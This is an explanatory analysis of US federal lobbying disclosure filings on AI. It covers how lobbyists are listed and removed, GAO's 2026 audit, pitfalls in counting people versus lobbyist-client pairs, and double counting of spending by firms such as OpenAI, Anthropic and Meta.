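Under Section 8 of the official guidance, a registrant can remove a lobbyist if lobbying took up less than 20 percent of the person's time for that client at the end of the quarter and the registrant does not expect it to reach 20 percent in the next quarter. A registrant can also remove a lobbyist who does not reasonably expect to make any more lobbying contacts.

For a short time in June 2009, firms could also remove anyone who made at most one contact a quarter. Some lawyers thought this conflicted with the Act, because a lobbyist could avoid registration by spacing out contacts. The House and Senate offices withdrew the option, according to McGuireWoods.

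A firm that removes a lobbyist has to record the removal on the update page of its LD-2, separately for each client. Leaving the name off a quarterly report or amending an old report to erase it is not enough. If a firm removes a lobbyist in March, the lobbyist must still file a contribution report in July for the months before the removal.

Firms can easily neglect to remove a lobbyist's name when that person leaves or changes jobs. Officials at the US Attorney's Office told GAO that many cases of missing contribution reports remain open because the people involved no longer lobby for the firm. Firms had probably failed to remove some of these people, while others may have owed a last report and never filed it. An old name on a registration inflates the AI lobbying counts, which rely on quarterly reports, only if the firm keeps copying the name onto those reports after the person has stopped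 working for the client.

### The 2026 audit

The best recent check on the names is GAO's June 2026 audit. GAO drew a random sample of 101 LD-2 reports from the 71,497 filed for the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. It left out reports with no lobbying activity or with less than $5,000 in income or expenses. The sampled reports listed 247 people, or about 2.4 each. GAO interviewed the filers, asked them to confirm what they had reported, and reviewed any documents they could provide.

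For 80 percent of reports, filers had documents for every individual who had lobbied. For 11 percent, they had documents for some of those individuals, and for 10 percent they had none. The figures add up to 101 because of rounding. The margin of error is up to 10 percentage points.

Filers had somewhat better support for other parts of their reports. They could document their income or expenses for 94 percent of reports and all their issue codes for 87 percent. When they reported lobbying the Senate, they could document it in 84 percent of cases, compared with 82 percent for the House and 81 percent for federal agencies. The agency figure has a margin of error of up to 14 points.

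A person may have lobbied even if no document shows it. Lobbyists have no legal duty to create or keep such records, though the official guidance recommends keeping supporting papers for six years. We would also expect a gap between the records for money and for people if everyone had reported honestly, since a firm has to send an invoice but can lobby by telephone without leaving a record.

The documents also do not show that the listed people met the legal test. An email to a Senate aide can prove that someone lobbied, but not that lobbying took up 20 percent of their time for the client. The 80 percent figure covers only the people who filers confirmed had lobbied in the quarter, not any others named on the form.

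GAO's correction to its earlier audits provides some evidence about those other names. From 2016 to 2024, GAO had mistakenly asked whether documents supported every person listed on a report. It then recalculated the results using only the people whom filers had confirmed.

| Year | Documents for every listed person | Documents for every confirmed person | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
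| 2016 | 68% | 68% | 0 |
| 2017 | 78% | 83% | 5 |
| 2018 | 76% | 82% | 6 |
| 2019 | 69% | 73% | 4 |
| 2020 | 64% | 69% | 5 |
| 2021 | 67% | 74% | 7 |
| 2022 | 69% | 74% | 5 |
| 2023 | 84% | 86% | 2 |
| 2024 | 73% | 84% | 11 |

The last column is the share of reports in which the only undocumented names were people the filer did not confirm had lobbied that quarter. It averages 5 percent over the nine years. If each of those reports had one such name, and reports listed about as many names as in the 2026 audit, these would make up roughly 2 percent of all listed names.

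That difference is a minimum, because it leaves out any report that had an unconfirmed name and also lacked documents for someone who did lobby. It also covers only people who should not have been on that quarter's report at all, so it would miss someone who made a few calls each quarter but never came near 20 percent, which is the kind of over-registration the practitioner described. The samples contained around a hundred reports a year, so the jump to 11 points in 2024 may be partly chance.

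The audit found other errors. In an estimated 22 percent of reports, a listed lobbyist may not have properly disclosed an earlier government post. About 2 percent of the reports with documented income or expenses were off by $10,000 or more. Filers amended nine of the 101 reports after GAO contacted them. Four lobbyists said they had worked with affiliated organisations, and one of them had not disclosed that work. None of the 247 people appeared to have a reportable criminal conviction.

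GAO also compared 160 contribution reports with federal election records and estimated that 7 percent of all contribution reports left out at least one contribution. Congress referred 12,391 cases of missing lobbying or contribution reports to the US Attorney's Office for the years 2016 to 2025, and filers had resolved about 46 percent of them by December 2025.

Of the 95 lobbyists whom GAO asked about quarterly reporting, 49 called it very easy, 36 somewhat easy and 10 somewhat or very difficult. This is weak evidence against the idea that confusion leads firms to list more people than they must, although someone who lists everyone to be safe would also find the form easy.

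The sample covered lobbying of every kind, for clients that included the National Hockey League, several city governments and the AI software company C3.AI. It is far too small to show whether firms that lobby on AI list more people than they need to.

### How listing habits affect comparisons

Adding a name puts little burden on a firm. The person has to file a short contribution report twice a year, and the client need not pay more. If the person is already registered for another client, leaving them off the list saves almost no work, because they must file that report anyway.

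Small nonprofits face a different choice, because listing their first lobbyist means registering and then filing every quarter. Alliance for Justice's factsheet for nonprofits, *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds*, says they have to register only if they meet every criterion. It also says that some charities can use definitions from tax law, which count fewer contacts with the executive branch as lobbying. Under those definitions, an employee who deals mainly with federal agencies might fall below the 20 percent threshold. Companies can use the tax definitions too, but doing so is less likely to keep a company with a large lobbying operation off the register.

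The number of lobbyists listed can be a poor guide to how much lobbying was done. In a hypothetical case, an AI company hires a lobbying firm that lists a team of six, but only two of them lobby, for 20 hours each in the quarter, or 40 hours in total. An opposing nonprofit has four full-time employees who each spend 15 percent of their time lobbying, or about 312 hours in total. None of the four is legally a lobbyist, and the nonprofit doesn't register. A count of lobbyists would show six for the company and none for the nonprofit, although the nonprofit did nearly eight times as much lobbying.

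Real cases will rarely be so extreme. Large companies also have executives and policy staff who lobby without reaching the 20 percent threshold, and outside firms may pad the lists of their nonprofit clients too. The distortion is therefore likely to be greatest when one side relies on outside firms and the other on a few employees. Counting lobbyist-client pairs can make it worse, because each extra name is counted once for every client it is listed under.

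## In-house staff, contract lobbyists and the counting of heads

A large company usually lobbies through its own employees and several outside firms, so its lobbyists' names appear on separate reports. To count the company's lobbyists, an analyst has to collect these reports, merge the names, and decide how much weight to give someone who also works for other clients.

### One company's lobbyists on several reports

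OpenAI's lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 involved five registrants. According to *Sam Altman*, a profile of the company's chief executive by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, OpenAI itself reported $1.02 million. It paid $150,000 to Miller Strategies, $80,000 to the law firm Akin Gump Strauss Hauer & Feld, and $50,000 each to DLA Piper and Mercury Public Affairs. An analyst who read only OpenAI's own report would miss the lobbyists at the four firms.

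The firms' filings name some of these people. Akin Gump's *Lobbying Registration* for OpenAI, which took effect on 21 November 2023, lists Ed Pagano, Reginald Babin, Hans Rickhoff and Casey Higgins. DLA Piper had begun lobbying for the company that October, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Akin Gump to Lobby in DC on ‘Hard’ Regulation Task* (2023). ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists Tony Samp, who heads DLA Piper's AI policy practice.

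Transformer's *Meet Meta's AI lobbying army* (2024) combined the lists for Meta in the first quarter of 2024 and found 30 lobbyists working on AI, 15 of them employees and 15 from outside firms. Another 33 people, at 14 agencies, lobbied for Meta on other issues. The total is 63, about a quarter of them in-house, if nobody appears in two of the groups and Meta had no employees who lobbied only on other subjects.

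Anyone merging lists also has to recognise the same client under different names. Congress.wiki lists Meta's in-house lobbying under *Meta Platforms, Inc. and Various Subsidiaries* and its work with the firm Avoq under *Meta Platforms, Inc.* The second record shows $320,000 over four filings, or $80,000 a filing, which matches the quarterly fee that Transformer gives for Avoq. Someone who looked up only the first record would conclude that Meta did all its own lobbying.

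### People, pairs and working time

An in-house lobbyist normally forms one lobbyist-client pair, while a contract lobbyist can form many. For 2025, Tanglis and O'Grady counted 3,570 lobbyists in 6,110 pairs, or about 1.7 AI clients each. The 2022 figures were 1,332 lobbyists and 1,672 pairs, or about 1.3 clients each. Most of the growth in pairs therefore came from more people lobbying, though the average lobbyist also had more AI clients.

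Dividing pairs by clients in Tanglis and O'Grady's data gives an average of 5.5 AI lobbyists per client in 2022 and 6.0 in 2025, an increase of about 8 percent. The number of clients more than tripled over the same period. Some companies may have expanded their teams a great deal, but most of the growth came from more organisations reporting AI lobbying.

The number of AI clients per lobbyist varies widely around the average of 1.7. If half of the 3,570 people were in-house lobbyists with one client each, the other half would average 2.4 AI clients. If three-quarters were in-house, the rest would average 3.8. A lobbyist at DLA Piper could have more than that, since Bloomberg Government lists OpenAI, Lazarus AI, the robotics company Boston Dynamics and the Association for Advancing Automation among the firm's clients. Contract lobbyists also have clients with no interest in AI, and neither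 count includes those clients.

Tanglis and O'Grady often call both pairs and people lobbyists, which makes the two easy to confuse. They write that clients "hired 1,672 lobbyists to lobby on AI issues" in 2022, meaning 1,672 pairs. Moore treated the pairs as people, reporting that 1,672 lobbyists were engaged in AI advocacy at the end of 2022 and that the number had "skyrocketed to 6,110" by 2025. But 6,110 people would be 45 percent of all federal lobbyists, which contradicts the one in four in Moore's headline.

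The industry figures also count lobbyist-client pairs, not individual people. Tanglis and O'Grady credit software and services companies with 1,448 lobbyists, "30% of total AI lobbyists", but these pairs make up only 24 percent of the 6,110. The published percentage seems to have been calculated without the pairs involving unions, universities and other non-corporate clients. Adding up the quarterly figures would also overcount, because a pair that lasts all year appears in each of the four quarters but only once in the annual total.

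A hypothetical case shows how much the counting rule can matter. Three AI companies have five in-house lobbyists each, and all three hire the same ten contract lobbyists. A safety group that wants stricter rules has four in-house lobbyists and hires five of those ten.

| Counting rule | Three companies | Safety group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15 + 10 = 25 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Lobbyist-client pairs | 15 + (10 × 3) = 45 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 5 to 1 |
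| People divided by number of clients | 15 + (30 ÷ 20) = 16.5 | 4 + (5 ÷ 20) = 4.25 | 3.9 to 1 |

The first rule counts how many individuals could approach an official for each side. Five people work for both sides, so the case involves 29 individuals, not 34. The second rule counts working relationships, which gives the companies 30 pairs for ten contract lobbyists. If the companies had hired the same ten through a single trade association, those lobbyists would account for only ten pairs, and the companies' total would fall from 45 to 25. A count of pairs therefore depends partly on how clients organise themselves.

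The third rule is meant to estimate working time. It assumes that in-house lobbyists work full-time for their employer and that each contract lobbyist divides their time equally among twenty clients. Contract lobbyists surely spend more time on some clients than others. If the companies' ten contract lobbyists spent half their time on the three companies together, and the safety group's five spent only 2 percent of theirs on the group, the totals would be 20 and 4.1, and the companies' advantage would again be close to five to one.

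Meta's fees suggest that one-twentieth is at least a reasonable order of magnitude. Transformer reports that in the first quarter of 2024 Meta paid $315,000 to the firms that employed its 15 outside AI lobbyists, or $21,000 per lobbyist. At an assumed rate of $800 an hour, that buys about 26 hours, or one-twentieth of a 520-hour quarter. Clients often pay a fixed retainer, so the actual hours could be well above or below this.

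None of the three rules accounts for what the lobbyists work on. Suppose the safety group's lobbyists work only on AI, while the companies' lobbyists each spend a fifth of their lobbying time on AI and the rest on tax, privacy and other matters. The companies' 16.5 full-time lobbyists would then do as much AI work as 3.3 lobbyists working on it full time, less than the safety group's 4.25. The two sides would be equal if the companies' lobbyists spent 26 percent of their time on AI. Lobbying reports don't list hours, so nobody can calculate the real percentage from them.

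### The count of 299

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an AI safety group, counted the federal lobbyists of four technology companies for 2024. Amazon had 126, Alphabet (Google's parent company) 90, Meta 65 and OpenAI 18, for a total of 299.

Green-Lowe used the figure to answer supporters of AI regulation who think advocates should hold back for now because an early campaign could provoke opposition. Green-Lowe argued that opposition would come whenever anyone introduced a serious bill, because a bill needs months to pass through committees and both chambers, and at least one of the four companies' 299 lobbyists would notice it. Green-Lowe also accepted that most of these lobbyists would have jobs even without AI safety advocacy, since the companies needed them for fights over copyright, electricity and privacy.

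The figure of 299 therefore covers lobbying on every subject. The table compares it with Transformer's count of AI lobbyists for the first quarter of 2024 and Tanglis and O'Grady's count for 2025.

| Company | All issues, 2024 | AI, first quarter of 2024 | AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 126 | not covered | 48 |
| Alphabet or Google | 90 | 23 | 45 |
| Meta | 65 | 30 | 55 |
| OpenAI | 18 | 11 | 28 or fewer |
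| Total | 299 | 64 without Amazon | 176 or fewer |

OpenAI had at most 28 AI lobbyists in 2025. Its exact number is not known from Tanglis and O'Grady's list of the clients with the most AI lobbyists, because the lowest count on that list is 28 and OpenAI does not appear on it.

On the 2025 figures, the four companies had at most 176 AI lobbyists, about 59 percent of Green-Lowe's total. The two numbers come from different years, but AI lobbying was growing, so the AI count for 2024 was probably even lower. The early 2024 figures give a smaller fraction. Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI had 64 AI lobbyists that quarter, compared with 173 lobbyists on all issues over the year, and eight of Alphabet's 23 worked only on issues related to its self-driving car company, Waymo. The annual number of AI lobbyists was higher than 64 because the quarterly count excludes people who lobbied on AI only later in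 the year.

Meta's total is the easiest to break down. In Transformer's figures for one quarter, Meta had 63 lobbyists, of whom 48 were contract lobbyists and 15 were employees. That is close to Green-Lowe's 65 for the year, which suggests that most of the 65 were contract lobbyists and that about half had no reported AI work for Meta early in the year. If the employees worked only for Meta and each contract lobbyist divided their time equally among twenty clients, as in the invented case, the 63 would amount to the working time of about 17 people.

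The total of 299 may also count some people more than once. Green-Lowe added up four company totals, so a contract lobbyist who worked for both Meta and Amazon would appear twice. The same is true of the 176. Removing the duplicates would require a list of names for each company. In-house staff would rarely appear on two lists, so the size of the correction depends mostly on how many contract lobbyists the companies share.

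Issue One, a political reform group, reached a very similar total for a different set of technology companies. It counted almost 300 people lobbying for Alphabet, ByteDance, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and X in 2024, or about one for every two members of Congress. Only Alphabet and Meta are also among Green-Lowe's four companies, so the similarity between the two totals is a coincidence and is not evidence that either is correct.

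Green-Lowe also leaves out Microsoft, which has one of the largest AI lobbying operations. According to Transformer, Microsoft had 68 lobbyists registered to work on AI in early 2024, more than twice as many as Meta. In 2025 it had 63, and adding them would bring that year's AI total to as many as 239. Microsoft's team seems to have grown little, since Public Citizen's earlier study had already found 60 for 2023, compared with 35 for Amazon.

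### Objections to the comparison

A practitioner replied to Green-Lowe that comparing 299 corporate lobbyists with a few small safety groups was misleading. Outside lobbyists usually have many clients and are unlikely to be strongly committed to one issue such as AI safety, so the practitioner would not compare them with full-time advocates. Firms also list people who do not have to register. The practitioner added that relations in Washington were friendlier than the comparison implied, and that Amazon lobbyists had helped with unrelated projects for free.

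Green-Lowe agreed that a count of lobbyists is a poor measure of influence, and said the 299 measured how many "pairs of eyes" might notice a bill. Green-Lowe thought a better measure would be total spending on in-house experts, outside lobbyists, advertising, public relations and campaign donations, and did not have those figures but was confident that industry spent far more than safety groups.

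The objections do little to weaken the narrower claim about noticing. If each lobbyist independently has a 2 percent chance of spotting a given bill in a month, the chance that at least one of 299 spots it is 99.8 percent. With 150 lobbyists the chance is still 95 percent, and it rises with every month the bill is pending. Colleagues read the same newsletters, so their chances are not really independent, but Congress publishes bills and a company needs only one person to watch for them. Having many clients may help a contract lobbyist notice relevant bills, because work for one client can turn up news that matters to another.

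But noticing a bill takes far fewer than 299 people, so the number adds little to Green-Lowe's argument. It would matter more for responding to the bill. A company with 126 lobbyists can move some of them from tax or privacy to an AI bill within days, while a safety group with four cannot. It makes sense to include people who do not yet work on AI when measuring this capacity, but contract lobbyists should get less weight because their other clients also want their time.

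Readers might also compare the 299 with another of Green-Lowe's figures. In 2025, Green-Lowe used websites and LinkedIn profiles to estimate that the equivalent of 55.75 full-time advocates and 202.5 researchers worked on AI governance in the United States. The estimate covered people who seemed to support some form of active governance. It left out government employees, most professors and students, and the ten staff of Green-Lowe's own organisation, which was short of money and expected to lose them.

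Green-Lowe classed people by job title, counting government relations associates and communications directors as advocates, and fellows and policy analysts as researchers. Managers and support staff were divided between the two groups according to their organisation's work. Green-Lowe calculated that even if every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy, at half the effectiveness of a professional, that would add the equivalent of only about ten advocates. The list of names is not public, so others cannot easily check the classifications.

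The figures 299 and 55.75 measure different things, so the ratio between them, more than five to one, is not a like-for-like comparison. The first counts listed people working on any issue, many of them part-time. The second estimates full-time-equivalent staff working on AI, including communications staff who may never meet an official.

The ratio changes considerably when lobbyists are roughly converted to full-time equivalents. If all four companies had Meta's mix of about one employee to three outside lobbyists, the 299 would be 71 in-house and 228 contract lobbyists. If each contract lobbyist had twenty clients, the 299 would be equivalent to about 83 full-time people. The companies would have to devote two-thirds of that time to AI to match the 56 advocates. This doesn't show that the sides were equal, because Meta's mix may be unusual and the companies' figure omits their own communications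 and policy staff. Other companies and trade groups also lobby on AI.

The practitioner thought that the teams working on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, were "more balanced" than the numbers suggested, but cautioned that this might be out of date after the fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The conversion above makes the impression plausible for that period. It is weak evidence about late 2026, since OpenAI's reported spending in the first quarter of this year was three times the $340,000 that Transformer gives for the same quarter of 2024.

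### A firm on both sides

The practitioner's most specific objection was that in 2024 several lobbyists from one firm represented both OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for protections against severe AI risks. The practitioner noted that some of the money from both sides therefore went to the same firm, but did not allege a conflict of interest.

In principle, one can check the claim by finding two registrations by the same firm, one for each client, and quarterly reports from 2024 that list the same people for both. The OpenAI filings are easy to find. Akin Gump and DLA Piper are the obvious firms to check, and Akin Gump's *Lobbying Registration* lists four names to look for.

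The practitioner did not name the firm, and the other half of the claim is less clear. ProPublica's *Lobbying Arrangements*, a list of clients that lobby on consumer issues, shows OpenAI as a client of Akin Gump. For the Action Fund, it shows only in-house lobbying, including monitoring proposals in Congress and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested AI models. But the list covers only one issue code and would omit a firm that lobbied for the Action Fund under computing or science, so the practitioner's claim is neither confirmed nor contradicted.

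If the claim is right, a comparison of sides needs a rule for counting lobbyists who work for both. It is reasonable to count them on both sides when comparing whom each side can call on, but they should count only once in a total of people working in AI lobbying. Leaving them out of both sides' counts would be wrong, since each client paid for their help. These problems don't arise when both sides hire the same firm but use different lobbyists, because the firm's separate reports list different names.

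### Connections and the value of an hour

Splitting each contract lobbyist evenly among their clients in a headcount treats an hour of their time as equal to an hour of anyone else's. But clients may be paying for access rather than hours. A former chief counsel who can get a senator's office to return a call could do more in ten minutes than a lobbyist the office doesn't know could do in a week.

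Two economic studies support this view. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, examined lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress. When a senator left office, the lobbying revenue of that senator's former staff immediately fell by about 24 percent, and the drop lasted. The senator's departure did not change what the lobbyists knew about policy, so the lost revenue is good evidence that clients had been paying for access to that senator.

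*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) examined whether lobbyists specialise in subjects or in politicians. It found that when a politician moved to a new committee, lobbyists with ties to that politician tended to start working on the new committee's issues. Expertise mattered too, as some specialists had access to politicians of both parties, but connections raised pay more consistently than expertise did.

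OpenAI's outside lobbyists fit this pattern. Babin was chief counsel to Senator Chuck Schumer until 2022 and was lobbying for OpenAI by late 2023. Schumer was then majority leader and, as Transformer notes, was leading the Senate's efforts to regulate AI. Pagano had been the Obama White House's liaison to the Senate. Samp had advised Senator Martin Heinrich, who sponsored the CREATE AI Act. ProPublica's record of Samp's work for OpenAI mentions the bill but does not show that Samp spoke to Heinrich about it.

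Meta's team had similar ties. In early 2024 it included two former Schumer aides. It also included former senior staff of Mark Warner and Thom Tillis, two senators who had recently proposed the Secure AI Act. One of Meta's outside lobbyists, Rick Dearborn, had been President Trump's deputy chief of staff.

Safety groups can buy connections as well. Control AI, a group that campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, hired lobbyists to work on bills about deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). ProPublica's *Lobbying by Control AI* lists Jennifer Bell, a former health policy adviser to the Senate Finance Committee, and Shawn Friesen, a former legislative director in the House. Bell's listed background is in health, so the group may have wanted knowledge of Congress more than of AI.

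The research gives good reason to think that one-twentieth of a well-connected lobbyist's time can be worth more than the same share of an average lobbyist's, but it does not establish how much more weight to give it. Revenue shows what clients will pay for access, and clients can overestimate what access will achieve. An analyst could use the former government posts listed on the filings to count connected lobbyists separately, but GAO found that many reports may omit these posts, so the count would probably be too low.

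### The Center for AI Policy's filings

An analyst can easily misread even a small lobbying operation, such as that of Green-Lowe's own organisation, the Center for AI Policy. It and the Center for AI Safety both registered their first lobbyists in late 2023. Borderlon reports in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* that each spent close to $100,000 in the last three months of that year. Transformer counted ten registered lobbyists between them in the first quarter of 2024, when the Center for AI Policy spent $77,501 and the Center for AI Safety spent $110,000.

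Legis1, a website that profiles lobbying organisations, states that the Center for AI Policy used "only in-house lobbyists" and names Brian Waldrip, Katherine Forscey and Green-Lowe. The Center's own reports would give that impression. But ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* shows that an outside firm registered to lobby for it on AI and technology, reported contacts with the House of Representatives in a third and a fourth quarter, and then ended the engagement.

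The outside team had experience in Congress. Cristina Antelo had been a legal fellow with the Senate Democratic Steering Committee, and Mark Williams had been chief of staff to two Republican representatives. Leaving the firm out would make the Center's operation look smaller and less well connected than it was.

The page has five rows of lobbyists, but they probably represent only four people. James Fitzella and James Fitezella are both listed as former professional staff of the Committee on Rules, and ProPublica warns that it may list a person twice when filings spell the name differently. A program that matched names exactly would count them as two people.

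In-house staff may also create duplicates. In ProPublica's list of consumer-issue lobbying, the Center for AI Policy appears as a client under in-house lobbying and again under two individual registrants, Green-Lowe and Jakub Kraus. An organisation normally registers on behalf of its employees, so the individual registrations may have been mistakes. An analyst who assumed that any registrant whose name differed from the client's was an outside firm would misclassify Green-Lowe, who ran the Center, as a contract lobbyist.

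The three sources together list eight different people: Waldrip, Forscey, Green-Lowe and Kraus, who registered under the Center's name or their own, and Antelo, Williams, Fitzella and Marisa Sanchez at the outside firm. Counting duplicate entries would give ten, and using Legis1 alone would give three. The eight may not all have worked in the same quarter, so the Center's team was probably smaller at any one time.

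Legis1's page also shows the effect of crediting a report's full amount to everyone named on it. The page lists the Center's total spending as $483,720 over nine filings, then gives a figure for each lobbyist.

| Lobbyist | Filings | Amount credited |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Waldrip | 5 | $356,219 |
| Katherine Forscey | 8 | $531,720 |
| Jason Green-Lowe | 9 | $483,720 |
| Sum of the three | | $1,371,659 |

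The three amounts add up to almost three times what the Center spent. Green-Lowe's figure equals the Center's total because Green-Lowe was on all nine filings. Forscey's figure is $48,000 higher than that total, although it covers only eight filings, so it must either include money from another client or registrant or contain an error.

Each person's amount is the value of the reports that name them, and it is misleading to read it as pay, a budget, or that person's share of the lobbying. The error grows with the number of people named. A $100,000 report would produce $200,000 in credits if it named two people and $1 million if it named ten, so firms that list whole teams would appear to have the most valuable lobbyists.

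Congress.wiki avoids this by assigning each lobbyist an equal share of a filing's amount. The Center reported $77,591 for the first quarter of 2025. If that report named all three people, each would be assigned $25,864, and the shares would add up to the amount on the form. The equal split is still a guess about who did the work, since a director who made two calls in the quarter would be assigned the same share as an employee who lobbied every day.

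## What the reported dollars contain

A lobbying firm reports its income from a client, while an organisation with in-house lobbyists reports its expenses, including any payments to lobbying firms. Adding the two kinds of report together counts some of the money twice, and at least one recent total for AI companies looks too high for this reason.

### Income and expenses

A firm's income figure covers everything it earned from the client for lobbying in the quarter, including travel and other costs it passes on. It leaves out payments for unrelated work, so a law firm that also defends the client in court reports only the lobbying part of the bill. The money counts in the quarter when the firm earned it, even if the client pays later.

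The dollar figure a lobbying firm reports is a poor guide to how much lobbying it did. In an example from the Clerk of the House, a lobbyist makes one contact for a client between April and June, and the firm reports $10,000 in fees for the quarter.

An organisation's reported expenses include salaries, office overheads, payments to outside suppliers and the time of employees who lobby but don't meet the legal definition of a lobbyist. Suppose the chief executive of a defence contractor flies to Washington to discuss a contract renewal with a covered official. The company must report the plane ticket and a share of the executive's pay, even if the executive spends far less than 20 percent of their time lobbying. It must also report the cost of the research assistant who wrote the talking points.

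This gives dollars one advantage over headcounts, which leave such people out.

The guidance accepts any reasonable system for estimating costs that the filer follows in good faith. An organisation can ask its professional staff what percentage of their time they spend on lobbying, and apply the average to its whole budget. If it lobbies out of a Washington office, it can avoid a detailed breakdown by reporting everything the office costs, plus any lobbying expenses that the office doesn't pay.

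These two approaches can give very different figures. If an organisation's only office is in Washington and costs $500,000 a quarter, and its staff spend 40 percent of their time on lobbying, it could report either $200,000 or $500,000 and still follow the guidance. The form does not show which approach the filer took. GAO found that filers could document their income or expenses for 94 percent of reports, but the organisation in this example could document either figure.

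### Small amounts and rounding

On the LD-2, a filer with less than $5,000 to report ticks a box and gives no figure. A filer with $5,000 or more rounds the amount to the nearest $10,000, so a firm that earned $5,700 from a client reports $10,000.

Rounding hardly matters for large companies. Anthropic's $1.97 million for the second quarter of 2026 could be off by $5,000 either way, or about a quarter of 1 percent. For a small group it can matter a lot. A group that spent $14,000 reports $10,000, and one that spent $16,000 reports $20,000, so the second appears to have spent twice as much as the first when it spent only 14 percent more. The lower box can also hide income. A firm with ten clients that each pay $4,900 earns $49,000 a quarter, but its reports contain no dollar figures.

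Some filers ignore the rounding rule. The Center for AI Policy reported $77,591 for the first quarter of 2025, when the instructions called for $80,000.

Journalists round the totals again, which can distort growth rates. Axios reported that Anthropic's spending rose by 344 percent, from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million a year later. But the company's second-quarter total was 26 percent higher than its first-quarter total, which implies that it spent about $1.56 million in the first quarter and that yearly growth was about 333 percent.

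### Counting the same money twice

An organisation must report the fees it pays to outside firms and the share of its trade association dues that goes to lobbying. The Clerk of the House tells organisations to ask each association for that share and add it to their own expenses.

Suppose a company reports $1,000,000 in lobbying expenses, including $400,000 in fees to a lobbying firm and $100,000 in dues that a trade association used for lobbying. The firm reports $400,000 in income from the company, and the association reports $600,000 in expenses.

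| Report | Amount reported | Part already in the company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Company | $1,000,000 | |
| Lobbying firm | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Trade association | $600,000 | $100,000 |
| Sum | $2,000,000 | $500,000 |

The three reports add up to $2 million, but the true total is $1.5 million, which is the company's $1 million plus the $500,000 the association raised elsewhere.

An analyst can easily remove most of the overlap by ignoring a firm's report whenever the client files its own, which brings the sum down to $1.6 million. The remaining $100,000 is harder to remove because the company's report has no separate line for dues. Leaving out the association's report as well would give $1.0 million, which is too low if the association's other members don't file. If they all file, their reports already include the other $500,000, and adding the association's report would count it twice.

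Dues also complicate comparisons between quarters. A member counts dues in the quarter when it pays them, while the association may spend the money over the whole year. A company that pays all its annual dues in January will appear to lobby more in the first quarter, even if its lobbying has not changed.

In the first quarter of 2026, for example, OpenAI reported $1.02 million in lobbying spending, and its four outside firms reported a total of $330,000. Adding all five reports gives $1.35 million, which counts the outside fees twice and overstates OpenAI's spending by about 32 percent. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) puts Anthropic's outside fees for the same quarter at $490,000. Adding those fees to Anthropic's own total would overstate its spending by about 31 percent.

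POGO may have made this mistake in its figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. It puts the three companies' combined spending at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 22 percent from the second quarter, which implies about $6.1 million for the second. But The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) gives second-quarter figures of $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI, a total of $4.42 million.

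A similar gap appears a year earlier. POGO's growth rate of about 60 percent implies a total of $4.7 million for the third quarter of 2025, but Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) gives $1.9 million for Nvidia, $920,000 for OpenAI and about $1 million for Anthropic, or about $3.8 million in all.

POGO's implied totals are therefore 23 percent above the companies' own reports in one quarter and 39 percent above in the other. Adding outside fees to OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals would inflate them by a similar amount, so double counting is the most likely explanation, though amended reports or filings under a second company name could also raise a total.

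If POGO's figure for the third quarter of 2026 has the same excess as its figure for the second, the three AI companies' own reports would come to about $5.4 million instead of $7.5 million. Meta reported $5.9 million for the same quarter, which is less than POGO's combined figure for the three companies but more than the corrected one. POGO's total of about $37 million since the start of 2024 may be too high for the same reason. POGO's growth rates should be more reliable, because an error that affects both quarters being compared partly cancels out.

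Totals that combine companies and trade associations can also count the same money twice. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) puts lobbying by 11 technology companies "along with their associated trade associations" at $20 million for the first quarter of 2026. That total includes some of the companies' dues twice unless Issue One subtracted them.

An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and miss part of a company's spending. For the first quarter of 2026, Axios gives $2.9 million for Google, while Fortune (2026) gives $4.13 million for its parent company, Alphabet, which files through several subsidiaries. An analyst who used only the Google figure would place the company far behind Amazon's $4.4 million, even though Alphabet's total is close to it.

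### Three accounting methods

An in-house total also depends on which definition of lobbying the organisation used. The organisation can choose the LDA's definition (Method A) or one of two definitions from the tax code. The tax definitions save some organisations from calculating their lobbying costs separately for Congress and the Internal Revenue Service.

| Method | Who can use it | State lobbying and appeals to the public | Federal executive branch |
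|---|---|---|---|
| A (LDA) | Any organisation with in-house lobbyists | No | All officials covered by the LDA |
| B (tax code, section 6033) | Charities that report lobbying to the tax authorities | Yes | Only lobbying about legislation |
| C (tax code, section 162(e)) | Companies, trade associations and some other tax-exempt groups | Yes | Lobbying about legislation, and other lobbying of the most senior officials |

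Lobbying firms can't use the tax methods. An organisation that chooses one must keep to it for the whole calendar year.

Under Method A, the total excludes the cost of state lobbying unless the work also supports federal lobbying. In one official example, a company wants a bypass built around a city. Its state lobbyists help write a plan for lobbying both levels of government, and their time counts because the company will use the plan in Washington. Fees to a firm that helps with the plan also count. The company does not count the cost of advertisements urging residents to contact their representatives.

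Totals reported under Methods B and C include spending on state lobbying and on this kind of appeal to the public, often called grassroots lobbying. The Clerk of the House tells filers using these methods that they may not subtract either cost, because the total has to match the one they give the tax authorities.

The tax definitions cover fewer dealings with the executive branch. Under Method C, lobbying on matters other than legislation counts only if it reaches officials such as the President, White House staff, cabinet members and their immediate deputies. Lobbying a lower-ranking political appointee at the Commerce Department to change an export rule would count under Method A but not under Method C. It wouldn't count under Method B either, because an export rule is not legislation.

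Consider an AI company that spends the following in one quarter:

- $800,000 on lobbying Congress
- $200,000 on lobbying lower-ranking appointees about an export rule
- $400,000 on lobbying state legislatures
- $100,000 on advertisements that urge voters to contact Congress about a bill

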